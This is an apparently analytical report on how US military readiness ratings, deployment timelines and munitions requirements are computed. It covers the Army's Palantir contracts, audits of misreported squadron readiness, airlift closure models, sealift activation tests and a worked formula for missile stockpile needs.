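This works only if the records are independent. Two dashboards that both draw on GCSS-Army will repeat the same wrong entry, so the Army can close one without losing a check on its data, but it would lose a check if companies stopped keeping their own counts. Pooling data can also expose errors, since an analyst who compares fuel and mileage records can find a truck recorded as using 200 litres of fuel without moving.

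The case for consolidation is therefore stronger, provided that someone still checks vehicles independently. This need not take much work. If 5 percent of a large fleet has the wrong status recorded, an inspector who checks 50 vehicles at random has a better than 90 percent chance of finding at least one error.

### What the Army could rebuild without Palantir

In July 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts for Palantir software into one agreement lasting up to ten years. The Army and other defence agencies could spend up to $10 billion under the agreement, with discounts for larger purchases and no more reseller fees (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army stressed that this ceiling did not commit it to buy anything, and said it would keep "driving robust competition".

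In September 2026, a Palantir subsidiary won a $48.1 million contract to replace nine ammunition management systems after a three-phase competition (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). But the Army judged bidders partly on their ability to combine data from older systems, which may favor a company that already runs the Army's central data platform. Each such contract also adds to the systems a later competitor would have to replace.

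The Army can rebuild basic readiness analysis by itself, because the original records are in GCSS-Army. *The Future of Readiness* (Weinerth and Lovato, 2025) explains how the Army's Combined Arms Support Command already does this with Microsoft software and 12 years of GCSS-Army transactions. The command plans at least ten AI models, including some to forecast fleet readiness and demand for parts, and is recruiting its own experts so that it doesn't rely solely on contractors. This reduces the Army's dependence on Palantir, but it adds some dependence on Microsoft and doesn't correct bad entries in the original records.

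The Army can also export at least some of what Vantage produces. Sulzona and Daker say the platform's distinguishing feature is that it gives other software direct access through programming interfaces. The Army would find it harder to move the rules for matching records from different systems, the access permissions, and the tools that soldiers have built with Palantir's development kits. Another supplier would probably have to recreate much of that.

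Army staff can check calculations they wrote themselves, but Palantir's underlying software is a commercial product, and the Army's announcement gives no terms for access to source code, export of data or help with a move to another supplier. Palantir says of its products in general that customers own their data and can export it in open formats. That would let the Army keep its records if it changed supplier, but it would still have to pay to rebuild everything that depends on them.

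The Army already depends on manufacturers in a similar way for repairs. Different manufacturers own the technical data for the Abrams tank, its engine and its transmission, and officials told GAO that the Army sends out repairs its own depots could do if they had that data.

The Army could test its dependence on Palantir by asking Combined Arms Support Command to rebuild one important Vantage dashboard from the original records and compare the results. Any difference would mean that one set of calculations has an error, and the time taken would indicate how long a wider replacement might take. For comparison, Palantir has 12 months to develop the new ammunition software.

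## How readiness ratings are computed and distorted

A dashboard such as Vantage can show how many of a brigade's trucks work, while a readiness rating grades the whole unit on its people, equipment, supplies and training. Planners consult these grades when they decide which units to send, so a wrong grade can lead them to pass over a unit that is ready or send one that isn't.

US units report their ratings in the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS), a classified database open to joint headquarters, the Joint Staff and Congress. Department of Defense policy requires the reports to inform the "development of military options" as well as wartime planning. The department also uses the system to help allocate forces among its commands.

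### From twenty trucks to one grade

Commanders submit two main assessments, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2024). The resource assessment compares what a unit has with what it needs for its full wartime mission. The capability assessment is the commander's own judgement of whether the unit can carry out its essential tasks.

The resource assessment grades personnel (P), equipment and supplies on hand (S), equipment condition (R) and training (T) separately. Each grade runs from 1, the best, to 4, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *Commanders Readiness Handbook* for Marine units. The overall grade, called the C-level, is normally the worst of the four. This rule makes sense because a company with working trucks but no drivers cannot move anything.

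The cut-offs vary with the service and the type of equipment. For example, a hypothetical transport company should have 20 trucks and earns top grades for personnel and training. Its grade for equipment on hand depends on the share of the 20 trucks it holds, and its grade for condition depends on the share of its trucks that work. In this example, both grades require 90 percent for a 1, 70 percent for a 2 and 60 percent for a 3.

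| Trucks held | Trucks working | On hand (S) | Condition (R) | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 100% (1) | 90% (1) | C-1 |
| 20 | 17 | 100% (1) | 85% (2) | C-2 |
| 20 | 14 | 100% (1) | 70% (2) | C-2 |
| 20 | 13 | 100% (1) | 65% (3) | C-3 |
| 18 | 13 | 90% (1) | 72% (2) | C-2 |
| 20 | 11 | 100% (1) | 55% (4) | C-4 |

One breakdown drops the company from the top grade to C-2, and the next three don't change its rating. Three more take it to the bottom grade. A company with 13 working trucks can also raise its rating from C-3 to C-2 by handing two broken ones to a depot, although it can't carry any more cargo.

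The rating also varies with luck. If each of the 20 trucks has a 90 percent chance of working on the reporting day, the company will have at least 18 working, and so rate C-1, in about 68 percent of months. It would rate C-2 in nearly all the others, even if its maintenance never changed.

The swings are larger for scarce equipment. Army rules have long graded a unit's most important items, known as pacing items, separately from the rest. An engineer company might have 100 vehicles, including four that lay bridges. If two of the bridge-layers break down and everything else works, 98 percent of its vehicles are fit, but only half of the bridge-layers are. Under the same cut-offs, the company drops to C-4. That rating is a fair warning before a river crossing, but it makes the company look less capable than it is in a desert with no rivers.

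A correct C-level can mislead in the same way whenever the operation is smaller than the mission the unit was designed for. For units already committed to a task, the Air Force has a separate measure that compares their resources with what the task requires. A planner who screens units by C-level before assigning one won't have that figure.

Commanders can also override a unit's overall grade. The U.S. Space Force requires a waiver from a commander who wants to raise it above the computed level. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the Pentagon had to tell Congress every quarter which units' commanders had raised or lowered their grades, and why. Congress has since rewritten its reporting requirements.

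### Reasons to inflate or deflate a rating

A low rating can look like a failure of command. The Air Force's rules forbid using readiness assessments as "a report card for unit performance", and an older U.S. Army regulation had a similar ban. Such bans are hard to enforce because the superior who reads a unit's rating usually also has a say in its commander's next promotion. In the example, a commander with 17 working trucks can keep the top grade just by delaying the recording of one fault.

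A low rating can also help a unit. The resource assessment is the main readiness report the Air Force uses to draw up its budget plan, so a unit that looks short of parts or people has evidence for its next request.

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) is the best-known account of false reporting. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers and professors at the US Army War College, held discussions with "scores" of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with some civilians. They heard about false reports on training, equipment, inspections and combat incidents. One captain had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, while believing that all of them would break down if he were ordered to move them the next day. He thought the figure didn't matter because nobody would act on it.

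Officers also described understating what they had. One said that units arriving in a combat zone listed shortages of equipment they had never lost, so that the Army would send more. Others said that ratings of allied local forces changed with the American rotation. According to one colonel, a new American unit would mark its partners down to red on arrival, and a departing unit would raise them from yellow to green. A commander choosing which local battalion could hold a town might therefore have relied on a rating that reflected the timing of the rotation more than the battalion's ability.

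Wong and Gerras do not say how they chose the officers, how many took part or how many admitted to false reports. Participants typically began by denying that they misreported anything. The admissions came after about 20 minutes, some of them when the researchers pressed for specifics. The officers may have overcome their reluctance to speak candidly, or they may have said what two senior colleagues seemed to want to hear. Either way, a planner cannot use the discussions to estimate what share of ratings is false, and many of the examples concern training paperwork, not unit ratings.

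Their explanation is better supported. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. A commander in that position must either report failure or report something untrue, and officers said reporting failure was seldom acceptable.

Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they knew much of the data was wrong and discounted it. But discounting doesn't correct the ratings. Suppose ten battalions all report 90 percent of their vehicles ready, but the true figure is 90 percent in five of them and 70 percent in the rest. A planner who marks them all down to 80 percent has the right average but the wrong number for every battalion. If the operation needs 85 percent, the planner will reject all ten, including the five that could do it and whose commanders reported honestly.

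### Ten Marine squadrons

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018) examined ten squadrons of F/A-18 fighters and CH-53E heavy-lift helicopters, mostly using reports from December 2017 to February 2018. Nine of the ten commanders did not report the "present state" of their aircraft, which Marine Corps rules required them to report. Five overstated the number of aircraft that could fly a mission by one to three. Four misreported whether they had the equipment for their essential tasks.

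The first finding is less serious than it sounds. Most of the nine had used an average for the previous month or figures from another day in the reporting period, and one had used a seven-day forecast. One commander said that superiors had told him to use a 30-day average, and a headquarters official confirmed that the Marine Corps had allowed it. Another commander thought that past performance or a forecast showed more accurately what his squadron could do.

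A monthly average of working aircraft is a dangerous guide for an operation tonight, though it can be a better guide than the current count for an operation next month. If a squadron has ten working aircraft for 20 days and four for the next 10 days, its monthly average is eight, twice the number it could launch on the last day.

Ratings based on a squadron's condition on a single day can also be distorted when the squadron knows the date in advance. Squadrons in one Marine air wing reported on the second Friday of each month, and those in another used data from the first of the month. A squadron could appear more ready by waiting until the day after to take aircraft apart. The auditors did not report that any squadron had done so. A monthly average would be much harder to manipulate this way.

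The finding about overstated aircraft is also limited, because the auditors compared two sections of the same readiness report rather than counting aircraft on the flight line. They called a number overstated if it was higher in the section on essential tasks than in the section on equipment. If the equipment section was also wrong, the true error could have been larger or smaller.

Some commanders overstated whether they had the equipment for their essential tasks, and one understated it. Two reported that they could equip all ten of their tasks when they lacked the aircraft, and a third reported that he could equip six when he lacked the support equipment. A fourth reported that his squadron could equip none of its eight tasks because he expected to be short of aircraft later, although it had enough for all eight at the time. A planner reading that report would have ruled out a squadron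 that met the standard.

The Inspector General blamed unclear rules and weak supervision, and did not accuse the commanders of dishonesty. Officers at the next level up were supposed to verify the reports, but they told the auditors they gave the reports only a cursory look. The auditors did not choose the ten squadrons at random, so the "nine out of ten" result can't be generalized to Marine aviation as a whole.

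The auditors originally set out to determine whether squadrons had enough fully mission capable aircraft, but they had to drop that question when the Marine Corps lowered the standard to mission capable during the audit. A squadron that fell short of the old standard could have met the new one without repairing any aircraft.

### Delays that disappear

A service can also make its figures look better by changing the target it measures them against. Before an Air Force aircraft enters a depot for an overhaul, planners set a target date for finishing the work. Mechanics often find unexpected corrosion or cracks, and the depot can then revise the date. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) found that depots often changed the target after finishing the job, to match the time the work had taken.

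In fiscal 2024, 73 percent of aircraft missed their original due date for depot work, but only 34 percent missed their revised one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*. The Air Force mainly reported the second figure. One F-15 fighter went into the depot for 151 days of work and stayed for three years, but the depot did not record it as late.

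A squadron expecting ten aircraft back from the depot would count on six or seven arriving on time if it used the reported rate, but only two or three if it used the rate based on the original dates. The problem has grown fast, since only 31 percent of aircraft missed their original dates in fiscal 2019.

Air Force officials said the revised dates avoid penalising depots for work that nobody could have foreseen. That is a good reason to judge depots by the revised dates, but planners need the original ones, just as they need the unadjusted figures rather than the adjusted rates behind the F-35 contractor's fees. GAO wants the Air Force to make the original date a primary measure, report separately how much of the delay was outside the depots' control, and limit changes to dates after the work is done. The Pentagon accepted these recommendations in May 2026, and all were still open when GAO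 published its findings.

### Tankers that cannot refuel

The main job of the Air Force's 476 tankers is to refuel other aircraft in flight, but they also carry cargo and patients. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) explains that a tanker that can do any one of these jobs may count as mission capable, even if it cannot pass fuel to another aircraft. A planner who used the mission capable rate to size an air campaign could send bombers towards a tanker that cannot refuel them.

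The fully mission capable rate has the opposite fault, because it leaves out tankers that can refuel but have some other defect, such as one that matters only for carrying patients. The share of tankers able to refuel must therefore lie between the two rates. If the rates were 70 and 40 percent, a commander with 100 tankers could have anywhere from 40 to 70 able to refuel. The Pentagon withheld the real rates from the public version of the review.

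Air Force Times' *US Air Force tanker availability figures may be inflated, study finds* (2026) read this as a sign that fewer tankers are available than the Air Force claims. GAO concludes more cautiously that the measures give an incomplete picture. It is reasonable to think that the mission capable rate overstates refuelling capacity, since its definition errs in that direction, but the public evidence does not show by how much. Even on that generous measure, the fleet fell short of the Air Force's standard every year from fiscal 2019 to 2025.

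In January 2025, the command that runs the tankers told units to stop counting the newer tanker, the KC-46A, as mission capable if it could not refuel. This helps, but the rule does not cover the older KC-135, which makes up more than three-quarters of the fleet. It also makes the KC-46A's rates before and after the change hard to compare.

The new rule may slightly understate the number of usable tankers. The Air Force defines the new category as aircraft that can fly but cannot refuel others through the boom, the rigid pipe that most of its own aircraft need. The KC-46A also trails a hose for refuelling Navy and allied aircraft. A KC-46A with a broken boom and a working hose would count as unfit, though it could still refuel a carrier's fighters.

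GAO recommended that the Air Force measure refuelling ability itself, and the service agreed. Outsiders may be unable to see whether the new measure works, because the Air Force no longer publishes its aircraft's mission capable rates, according to Aviation Week's *Watchdog Report Details KC-135, KC-46 Readiness Issues* (2026).

### What automatic data feeds would fix

In the Marine squadrons that the Inspector General examined, people typed the same information three times. Mechanics entered each aircraft's condition in a maintenance system. Maintenance staff then copied it into a daily status report and could apply their own judgement as they did so. The commander or a deputy used that report to fill in DRRS. In February 2018 a Marine Corps official expected the maintenance system to feed the readiness reports automatically within two years.

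A direct feed would have prevented many of the errors that the auditors found. It would make every squadron report at the same time, and it could put the same number of aircraft in both sections of the report. It would not prevent or correct false entries in the maintenance system.

The Marine Corps had already faced such a case in January 2001, when it removed the commander of its Osprey training squadron, VMMT-204, after an anonymous letter and a secret recording accused him of telling his Marines to falsify maintenance records. Two Ospreys had crashed the previous year, killing 23 Marines. The Pentagon was about to decide whether to put the aircraft into full production, and a good readiness record would have supported approval. An automatic feed would have sent the falsified records straight to headquarters, where they would have seemed more credible because no commander appeared to have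 handled them.

Osprey data remained a problem years later. Marine Corps Times' *Osprey readiness a challenge years after troubling report* (2015) reports that in October 2013 the Inspector General found the aircraft's readiness was between 45 and 58 percent from fiscal 2009 to 2011, against a goal of 82 percent. The Inspector General also found that some of the underlying data was unreliable.

Automatic feeds therefore remove some errors but shift the pressure to make others onto the mechanic or clerk who makes the first entry, who is junior to the commander and less able to refuse an order. The false labour times in the Army's maintenance records show what people enter when a superior wants a certain number. The Navy has had a similar problem with personnel data. GAO told senators in March 2026 that unreliable crewing data had kept the Navy from knowing the size of its gaps in skill and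 experience.

Better controls on data entry would help. During the 2018 audit, the Inspector General noticed that several people could alter pilots' training records up to 30 days after a flight. The Marine Corps has since restricted who can certify them. A system could also keep every earlier version of an entry, so an inspector could see which faults changed status the day before a report was due.

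### Commanders' judgement and surprise inspections

The general in charge of Marine aviation objected when the Inspector General recommended relying only on the maintenance system. He agreed to use its data for the aircraft grade, but argued that neither this system nor the Marine Corps' other readiness tool necessarily showed whether a unit was fit for combat or how long it could keep operating. He said a commander's assessment was the most important description of what a unit could do.

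He had a point, because a truck waiting for a part that arrives tomorrow counts the same in a computed grade as one waiting for a part that nobody makes. A company that has lost its only two good mechanics may also get full marks. The auditors replied that the second tool he wanted to keep drew on subjective reports and let users change or delete maintenance data. Showing the commander's view, with reasons, beside the computed grade instead of replacing it can meet both concerns.

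A surprise inspection is the most direct test of either figure. Outside inspectors would arrive without notice, choose some of the vehicles the unit had reported as ready, and have soldiers drive them 50 kilometres. Suppose a company reports 18 trucks ready but only 12 of them could finish the drive. If the inspectors picked five of the 18 at random, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one would fail.

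One failure would prove little about one company, because even trucks in good condition sometimes break down. But across many units, the gap between the reported rate and the rate on a random day would show how much the ratings exaggerate readiness. It would also reveal units that get their equipment working for the reporting date and let it deteriorate afterwards.

Surprise inspections interrupt training, and a commander who fears one may keep the best vehicles parked. Wong and Gerras would be wary of adding another requirement, because they think excessive demands cause much of the dishonesty. Officers told them that some units made up the inspections the Army requires when a new company commander takes over, so the inspectors would have to come from outside the unit. Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements and asking leaders to accept a unit's report of 85 percent.

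A cheaper check is for a unit's headquarters to compare its last rating with the number of vehicles that leave on time whenever the unit is ordered out for a deployment or large exercise. If the headquarters recorded both the commander's grade and the computed grade, it would learn after a few dozen departures which was the better forecast.

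## Computed deployment timelines

A unit with the top readiness rating is little help to a commander if it arrives a week late. US planners estimate arrival times by running a plan's deployment data through software that simulates the ships, aircraft, ports and airfields involved. The main result is a closure date, the day the last part of the force reaches its destination. If that day is later than the plan allows, the plan fails the feasibility test.

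### What the deployment data contain

American planners call the database behind a deployment the TPFDD, short for time-phased force and deployment data. Each entry covers a unit, part of a unit or a block of supplies. It gives the number of people and the weight, size and type of cargo, because a tank and a pallet of food need different aircraft. It also gives the load's starting point, the ports or airfields on its route, its final destination and whether it travels by air or sea.

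The entry then gives the date the load will be ready to leave, the earliest and latest dates it should land, and the date the commander needs it in place. The earliest date matters because a unit that lands too soon takes up space and uses supplies before it has anything to do. When two loads need the same ship, the one with the higher priority goes first.

Many entries also depend on one another. Port workers have to arrive before the ships they will unload, and fuel trucks before the tanks run out of fuel. A planner who delays one entry can disrupt several others, even though every line in the database still looks correct.

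### Running the feasibility test

U.S. Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM), which moves forces for all the services, tests deployment data with the Joint Flow and Analysis System for Transportation (JFAST). A second program, the Analysis of Mobility Platform (AMP), simulates movement by air, sea, road, rail and pipeline. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Military Transportation Modeling*, planners use AMP in current crises and for the war plans that Congress requires.

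The program starts a run by matching each load to a ship or aircraft that can carry it. It then moves the loads along their routes and applies the limits of each port and airfield, so an aircraft has to wait if every parking place is full. When the last piece of a unit arrives, the program records the unit's closure date and compares it with the required date. Planners look for a common cause among the late units, such as a crowded port. They might then run the program again with another port, with some cargo sent by sea instead of air, or with different priorities, though moving one unit up the queue usually moves another down.

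The way a program schedules transport can also cause late arrivals. Damm (1998), in *A Comparison of the Force Deployment Estimator (FDE)*, compared the FDE, which the Joint Staff then used, with two other models on three scenarios. The FDE tried a number of schedules and kept the best, which delivered 44 percent of unit cargo on time. A model that used mathematical optimisation to choose the schedule delivered 67.7 percent. A planner who had only the FDE might have blamed a shortage of ships for delays that better scheduling would have avoided.

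The comparison was slightly uneven, because the Estimator could not handle routes with more than four legs and needed a simplified network. It also crashed if Damm set it to try more than 26 schedules. Optimised schedules have a weakness too, because ships break down and dispatchers do not know in advance which ones will.

JFAST once left out refuelling in flight. USTRANSCOM ran a project to add it in fiscal 2007 and 2008, and the command's *Total Transportation Feasibility Model* called the work "essential, and overdue". An aircraft that refuels in the air can skip a crowded stop, so leaving this out could make a workable plan look late. But tankers also compete for fuel and parking, which the project was meant to model too, so earlier runs could have been either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

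### Two more hours on the ground

Suppose a plan needs 15,000 tons of equipment to arrive by air within 15 days of the first landing. Sixty aircraft each carry 45 tons and take 2.5 days to make a round trip. Together they make 24 landings and deliver 1,080 tons a day, so the equipment arrives in about 14 days and the plan meets its deadline.

The destination airfield has four parking places. If each aircraft spends four hours on the ground, the airfield can handle 24 arrivals a day, exactly as many as the fleet can provide. If unloading takes two hours longer, the airfield can handle only 16. Deliveries fall to 720 tons a day, the force takes about 21 days to deploy, and the plan fails. Even half an hour more on the ground would lengthen the deployment to 15.6 days.

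Gill (2005), in *Output Analysis and Comparison of Deployment Models with Varying Fidelity*, gives a general formula for this kind of calculation:

closure in days = [(N − 1) × I + T] / 24

N is the number of flights, I is the number of hours between them, and T is the time the first aircraft takes to load, fly and unload. The number of aircraft, their permitted flying hours and the airfields each set a minimum interval between flights, and I is the longest of the three. In the example, N is 334, and the slower unloading raises I from 1 hour to 1.5. The example omits T because its timeline starts at the first landing.

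Since only the longest interval counts, adding aircraft does not speed up deliveries to a crowded airfield. At 16 arrivals a day, 40 of the 60 aircraft would be enough. The staff would do better to look for a second airfield or more unloading equipment. It could also tell the commander that 10,800 tons, or 72 percent of the force, would still arrive by day 15. That might be enough to begin the operation, but a report that gives only the closure date would omit this figure.

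### Four models of one brigade

In October 1999 the US Army's chief of staff set a goal of putting a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours of the first takeoff. In 2002 USTRANSCOM studied whether it could do this with a Stryker brigade, which uses wheeled armoured vehicles and is lighter than a tank brigade. Gill, then an Air Force captain, took two models from that study and added two of his own.

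The simplest of the four models was a spreadsheet that used fixed averages. Gill made a second version in which aircraft loads and time on the ground varied at random. He also built a basic simulation that followed each aircraft from stop to stop. The fourth model was the Air Force's Airlift Flow Model, which had more than 60,000 lines of code. It simulated loading each piece of cargo and aircraft competing for parking, servicing and fuel.

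Each model simulated moving 14,663 short tons (about 13,300 tonnes) over ten routes, such as Louisiana to Venezuela and Washington state to Angola. Gill compared the models in three cases that varied in the number of aircraft and the share of flights carrying ammunition or other dangerous cargo. The table gives the average closure time in days, with the number of routes that met the four-day goal in brackets.

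| Aircraft | Flights with dangerous cargo | Spreadsheet | Spreadsheet with random variation | Basic simulation | Airlift Flow Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 8.8 (0) | 12.1 (0) | 12.2 (0) | 11.1 (0) |
| 144 | 25% | 5.5 (2) | 7.0 (1) | 8.2 (0) | 9.3 (0) |
| 235 | 25% | 5.3 (3) | 7.0 (1) | 8.1 (0) | 9.1 (0) |

With 90 aircraft, the brigade could not meet the goal on any route in any of the four models. With 144, the result depended on the model. The spreadsheet estimated that the brigade could get from Louisiana to Venezuela in 3.1 days, while the Airlift Flow Model estimated 5.5. An officer using the Airlift Flow Model would have ruled out an option that an officer using the spreadsheet would have presented to the commander as available.

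The spreadsheet gave a shorter time than the Airlift Flow Model in all 30 comparisons, by a third on average. Gill suggests using a model like the spreadsheet to set a lower bound on the time, since a plan that fails the optimistic test will almost certainly fail the detailed one. This is a sensible way to screen plans quickly, provided nobody treats a pass as proof that the plan will work.

In all the models, the bottleneck was parking for aircraft with dangerous cargo. Increasing the number of aircraft from 144 to 235 saved less than a quarter of a day in every model. Aircraft with dangerous cargo have to park well away from buildings and other aircraft, and few airfields had room for many. Lajes in the Azores, a stop on three of the routes to Africa, had one such parking place. If half the flights needed it, Lajes could in effect handle only two aircraft at a time, or four if a quarter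 of the flights did. Splitting the ammunition differently between flights, or building more of these parking places, would probably have saved more time than adding 91 aircraft.

Two models can also give the same average time but different risks of delay. For the route to Angola with 90 aircraft, both of Gill's models gave an average of about 19 days. Over 1,000 trials, the spreadsheet with random variation gave times from 13 to 43 days, while the simulation gave times from 18 to 21 days. The spreadsheet drew one load and one delay for all aircraft of the same type, so a bad draw slowed them all. The simulation drew them separately for each aircraft, so good and bad draws mostly cancelled out. The wider range is more realistic if one cause, such as broken loading equipment, delays every flight.

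All four models may have overestimated how much each aircraft would carry. They used averages from simulated loading of 77.9 short tons for the C-5 transport and 56.9 for the smaller C-17. Gill cites a 2004 study of actual flights for the Iraq war that found averages of about 50 and 29. With those loads, the fleet of 90 aircraft would need roughly 366 flights instead of 215 to move the brigade, assuming both types flew equally often. Armoured vehicles are dense, so loads might be heavier for a Stryker brigade than for the mixed cargo sent to Iraq, but the gap is large enough to matter.

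Gill treated the Airlift Flow Model's results as the truth because flying a whole brigade around the world to check them would have cost too much. He calls his own conclusions "speculative at best". The study is strong evidence that the choice of model can determine whether a plan passes, but it cannot show which model was closest to reality.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, refused to be bound by a prepared deployment sequence, whereas Moltke had treated the railway timetable of 1914 as fixed. Rumsfeld had commanders submit separate requests for groups of units, and he or his deputy could approve, change or reject each one. *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (Perry, Darilek and colleagues, 2015), a history for the research organisation RAND, describes this process and its effects.

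Rumsfeld's reason was diplomatic. Shanker (2003) reported during the war, in *Calling Troop Levels Adequate, Rumsfeld Defends War Planning*, that Rumsfeld said "either everything went or nothing went" under the prepared system, while President George W. Bush wanted forces to build up gradually in support of talks at the United Nations. The concern was legitimate, because an order to send the whole force at once could have looked like a decision to fight while diplomats were still negotiating.

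Support units suffered most because senior officials understood what a combat brigade was for, but it was hard to show what one more truck unit would add to the fighting. Perry and colleagues give the example of a brigade in the 3rd Infantry Division that asked for 14 tractors with trailers, 12 heavy trucks for ammunition and five water tanks, and got two five-ton trucks. Reservists, whose call-up followed a fixed series of steps, often arrived at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and the Army never used some of those it called up.

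Brigadier General Charles Fletcher, who was responsible for supplying Army forces in and around Iraq, said his staff had spent about a year building a force with strong control of its support units. After the decision to send only half the combat force, he said, "we only had a very short time to adjust".

The 3rd Infantry Division invaded with about five days of food and water and expected its first resupply after two days. The resupply came after six days, when some units had a day's supply or less. The missing trucks contributed to the delay, as did a sandstorm, crowded roads and a decision to start the war two days early.

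Less than two weeks into the war, Army officers, some of them retired, told reporters that Rumsfeld had interfered in the details of the deployment to prove that a smaller, lighter force could win. They pointed out that cargo ships had been available for the heavy units still on their way. "We made this harder than it had to be," one senior officer told Shanker. Rumsfeld replied that the plan was essentially the work of General Tommy Franks, the commander of the war, and Franks said he had not asked for more troops before the invasion. But members of Rumsfeld's circle said he was central to shaping the plan. They also argued that extra divisions waiting in Kuwait would have been hard to supply and an inviting target for chemical weapons.

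Baghdad fell in three weeks, and Perry and colleagues found no documented case in which supply problems impeded operations. The Third Infantry Division's postwar report states that many units ran "dangerously low" on ammunition, fuel and water. Perry and colleagues thought fuel was plentiful, but the two accounts are otherwise compatible, because a unit can run very low on supplies without having to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq War*, written in June 2003, describes the sceptics' argument that a better Iraqi effort to cut the long supply lines might have caused a serious setback.

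Rumsfeld had good reason to want a deployment sequence he could start in stages, but he mistakenly let officials judge trucks separately from the brigades that needed them. Planners could have divided the sequence into smaller packages, each with its own transport and supply units, and still let him decide when to send each one.

### Ships that could not sail on time

In a major war, nearly 90 percent of Army and Marine Corps equipment would go by sea. Much of it would travel on government cargo ships that sit in port with small crews until a crisis. These ships are meant to be ready to sail within five days of an order.

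USTRANSCOM tested this in September 2019 by ordering 33 of the 61 ships to activate, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. Defense News reported that, based on the results, fewer than half the fleet's ships would be fully prepared to get under way in a crisis. In its report on the exercise, USTRANSCOM warned of delays to force closure. A deployment run that assumed every ship would sail on the fifth day would have produced too optimistic a timeline.

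Late sailings affect a closure date more than the average on-time rate suggests, because a unit closes only when all its equipment has arrived. Suppose a brigade's equipment is spread over five ships, each with an independent 50 percent chance of sailing on time. On average, half the equipment leaves on schedule, but there is only a 3 percent chance that all of it does. Even if each ship were 90 percent reliable, that chance would be only 59 percent. The late ship might also carry equipment the rest of the brigade needs, such as fuel trucks.

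Readiness reports had not given reliable warning. In January 2020 the DoD Inspector General found that the Navy's Military Sealift Command had accepted reports on 35 of the ships without checking them. The reports came from the Maritime Administration, the civilian agency that maintains the ships. The Pentagon had spent $477.8 million over three years on maintaining and repairing those ships. Operators also had a reason not to report faults, because most government contracts pay them a different rate when a ship is not ready for its mission, according to gCaptain.

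The five-day goal may be stricter than necessary. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* concludes that required arrival times for the ships are earlier than the rest of the delivery system can reasonably support. If a brigade needs ten days to reach the port by rail, a ship that is ready on day eight does not delay the brigade. RAND also doubts that activation exercises accurately reflect the ships' readiness. The 2019 result is therefore a poor measure of how late a particular force would be, but it is better evidence than an untested assumption that every ship will sail on time.

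Plans can overstate the supply of people in the same way. Perry and colleagues report that the Army had accurate contact details for only about 65 percent of its Individual Ready Reserve, former soldiers it can recall. It could probably mobilise about 60 percent of those, so a plan that counted on the whole list would get fewer than 40 percent of the people on it.

### Deployment under attack

The ships in the 2019 exercise did not have to sail under fire. The Stryker study assumed that the destination airfield would be safe, that weather would cause no delays, and that foreign governments would immediately grant permission to fly over their territory. An enemy with long-range missiles could make the airfield unsafe on the first day of a war.

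In the 60-aircraft example, each aircraft spends four hours on the ground. If an attack destroys one of the airfield's four parking places, the limit falls from 24 arrivals a day to 18, and the deployment takes 18.5 days instead of 14. Losing 15 of the aircraft would have the same effect, because the remaining 45 can make only 18 deliveries a day.

If the enemy both damages the airfield and destroys aircraft, the deployment would still take about 18.5 days, because the smaller fleet can deliver 18 loads a day and the damaged airfield can receive 18. It would take somewhat longer if flights arrived in bunches and had to queue. A planner might instead cut capacity by a quarter for the airfield and by another quarter for the aircraft, which gives a false limit of nearly 25 days. Multiplying the losses would be right only if each one reduced what the other had left, as when the attack also cuts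 the amount that each surviving aircraft can carry.

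## Munitions requirements and stockpiles

Forces that arrive on time still need enough munitions, meaning shells, bombs, missiles and torpedoes. The Pentagon calculates years ahead how many of each it needs, and the services use the result when they decide what to buy. In a crisis, the stock they actually bought limits which strikes commanders can order and which bases and allies they can protect.

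### From a target list to an order for missiles

The Department of Defense's *DoD Munitions Requirements Process* (2009), last amended in 2018, sets out a two-year cycle. Policy officials choose which wars to plan for. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates what the enemy will have and how quickly it could repair what US forces destroy. For current war plans, regional commanders then divide the enemy's forces among the services, by type of target and phase of the war. Each service works out which weapons, and how many, it would use against its share.

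Which wars the military plans for directly affects how many munitions it orders. The Navy's latest budget request includes enough torpedoes to fight two major regional conflicts at once, according to Seapower (2026), so planning for only one would shrink the order.

The instruction gives no formula for the services' part of the work, but for a single type of weapon the calculation comes down to something like this:

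C = (N × h) / (s × r × p)

C is the combat requirement, N is the number of attacks, and h is the number of hits each attack needs. s is the share of weapons that survive until launch, r is the share of those that work, and p is the share of working weapons that get past the enemy's defences. The total requirement is C plus weapons for current operations, training and testing, and forces that are not in the war, including those in other theatres.

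Suppose an enemy has 300 targets and each needs two hits. The enemy destroys 10 percent of the missiles before launch, 10 percent of the rest malfunction, and air defences shoot down 20 percent of those that work, so each attack on a target needs about 3.1 missiles. The enemy can repair half of the targets, such as runways, in ten days, so the force attacks those 150 again every ten days. The service also wants 800 missiles for training, current operations and other theatres.

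| Length of war | Attacks | Combat requirement | Total requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 300 | 926 | 1,726 |
| 30 days | 600 | 1,852 | 2,652 |
| 90 days | 1,500 | 4,630 | 5,430 |
| 180 days | 2,850 | 8,796 | 9,596 |

The enemy and the missile are the same in every row. Planning for six months instead of one multiplies the combat requirement by 4.75 and the total by 3.6. The combat requirement would rise by only 60 percent if air defences shot down half of the missiles instead of a fifth. Planners cannot test their estimate of a war's length the way engineers can test a missile's reliability.

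Planners may also assign the same targets to more than one unit, in case the enemy is not where they expect. If two services each prepare to attack 60 percent of the targets, together they need weapons for 120 percent. The instruction requires planners to justify each such addition and state how many targets it adds, so this safety margin is at least visible.

The services calculate one version of the requirement from the stocks they expect to have, and regional commanders use it to judge the risk in their war plans. A second, "unconstrained" version guides purchases, but even this may take account of "reasonable production capacity". Low production capacity can therefore keep the requirement low, which leaves nobody with a reason to expand capacity.

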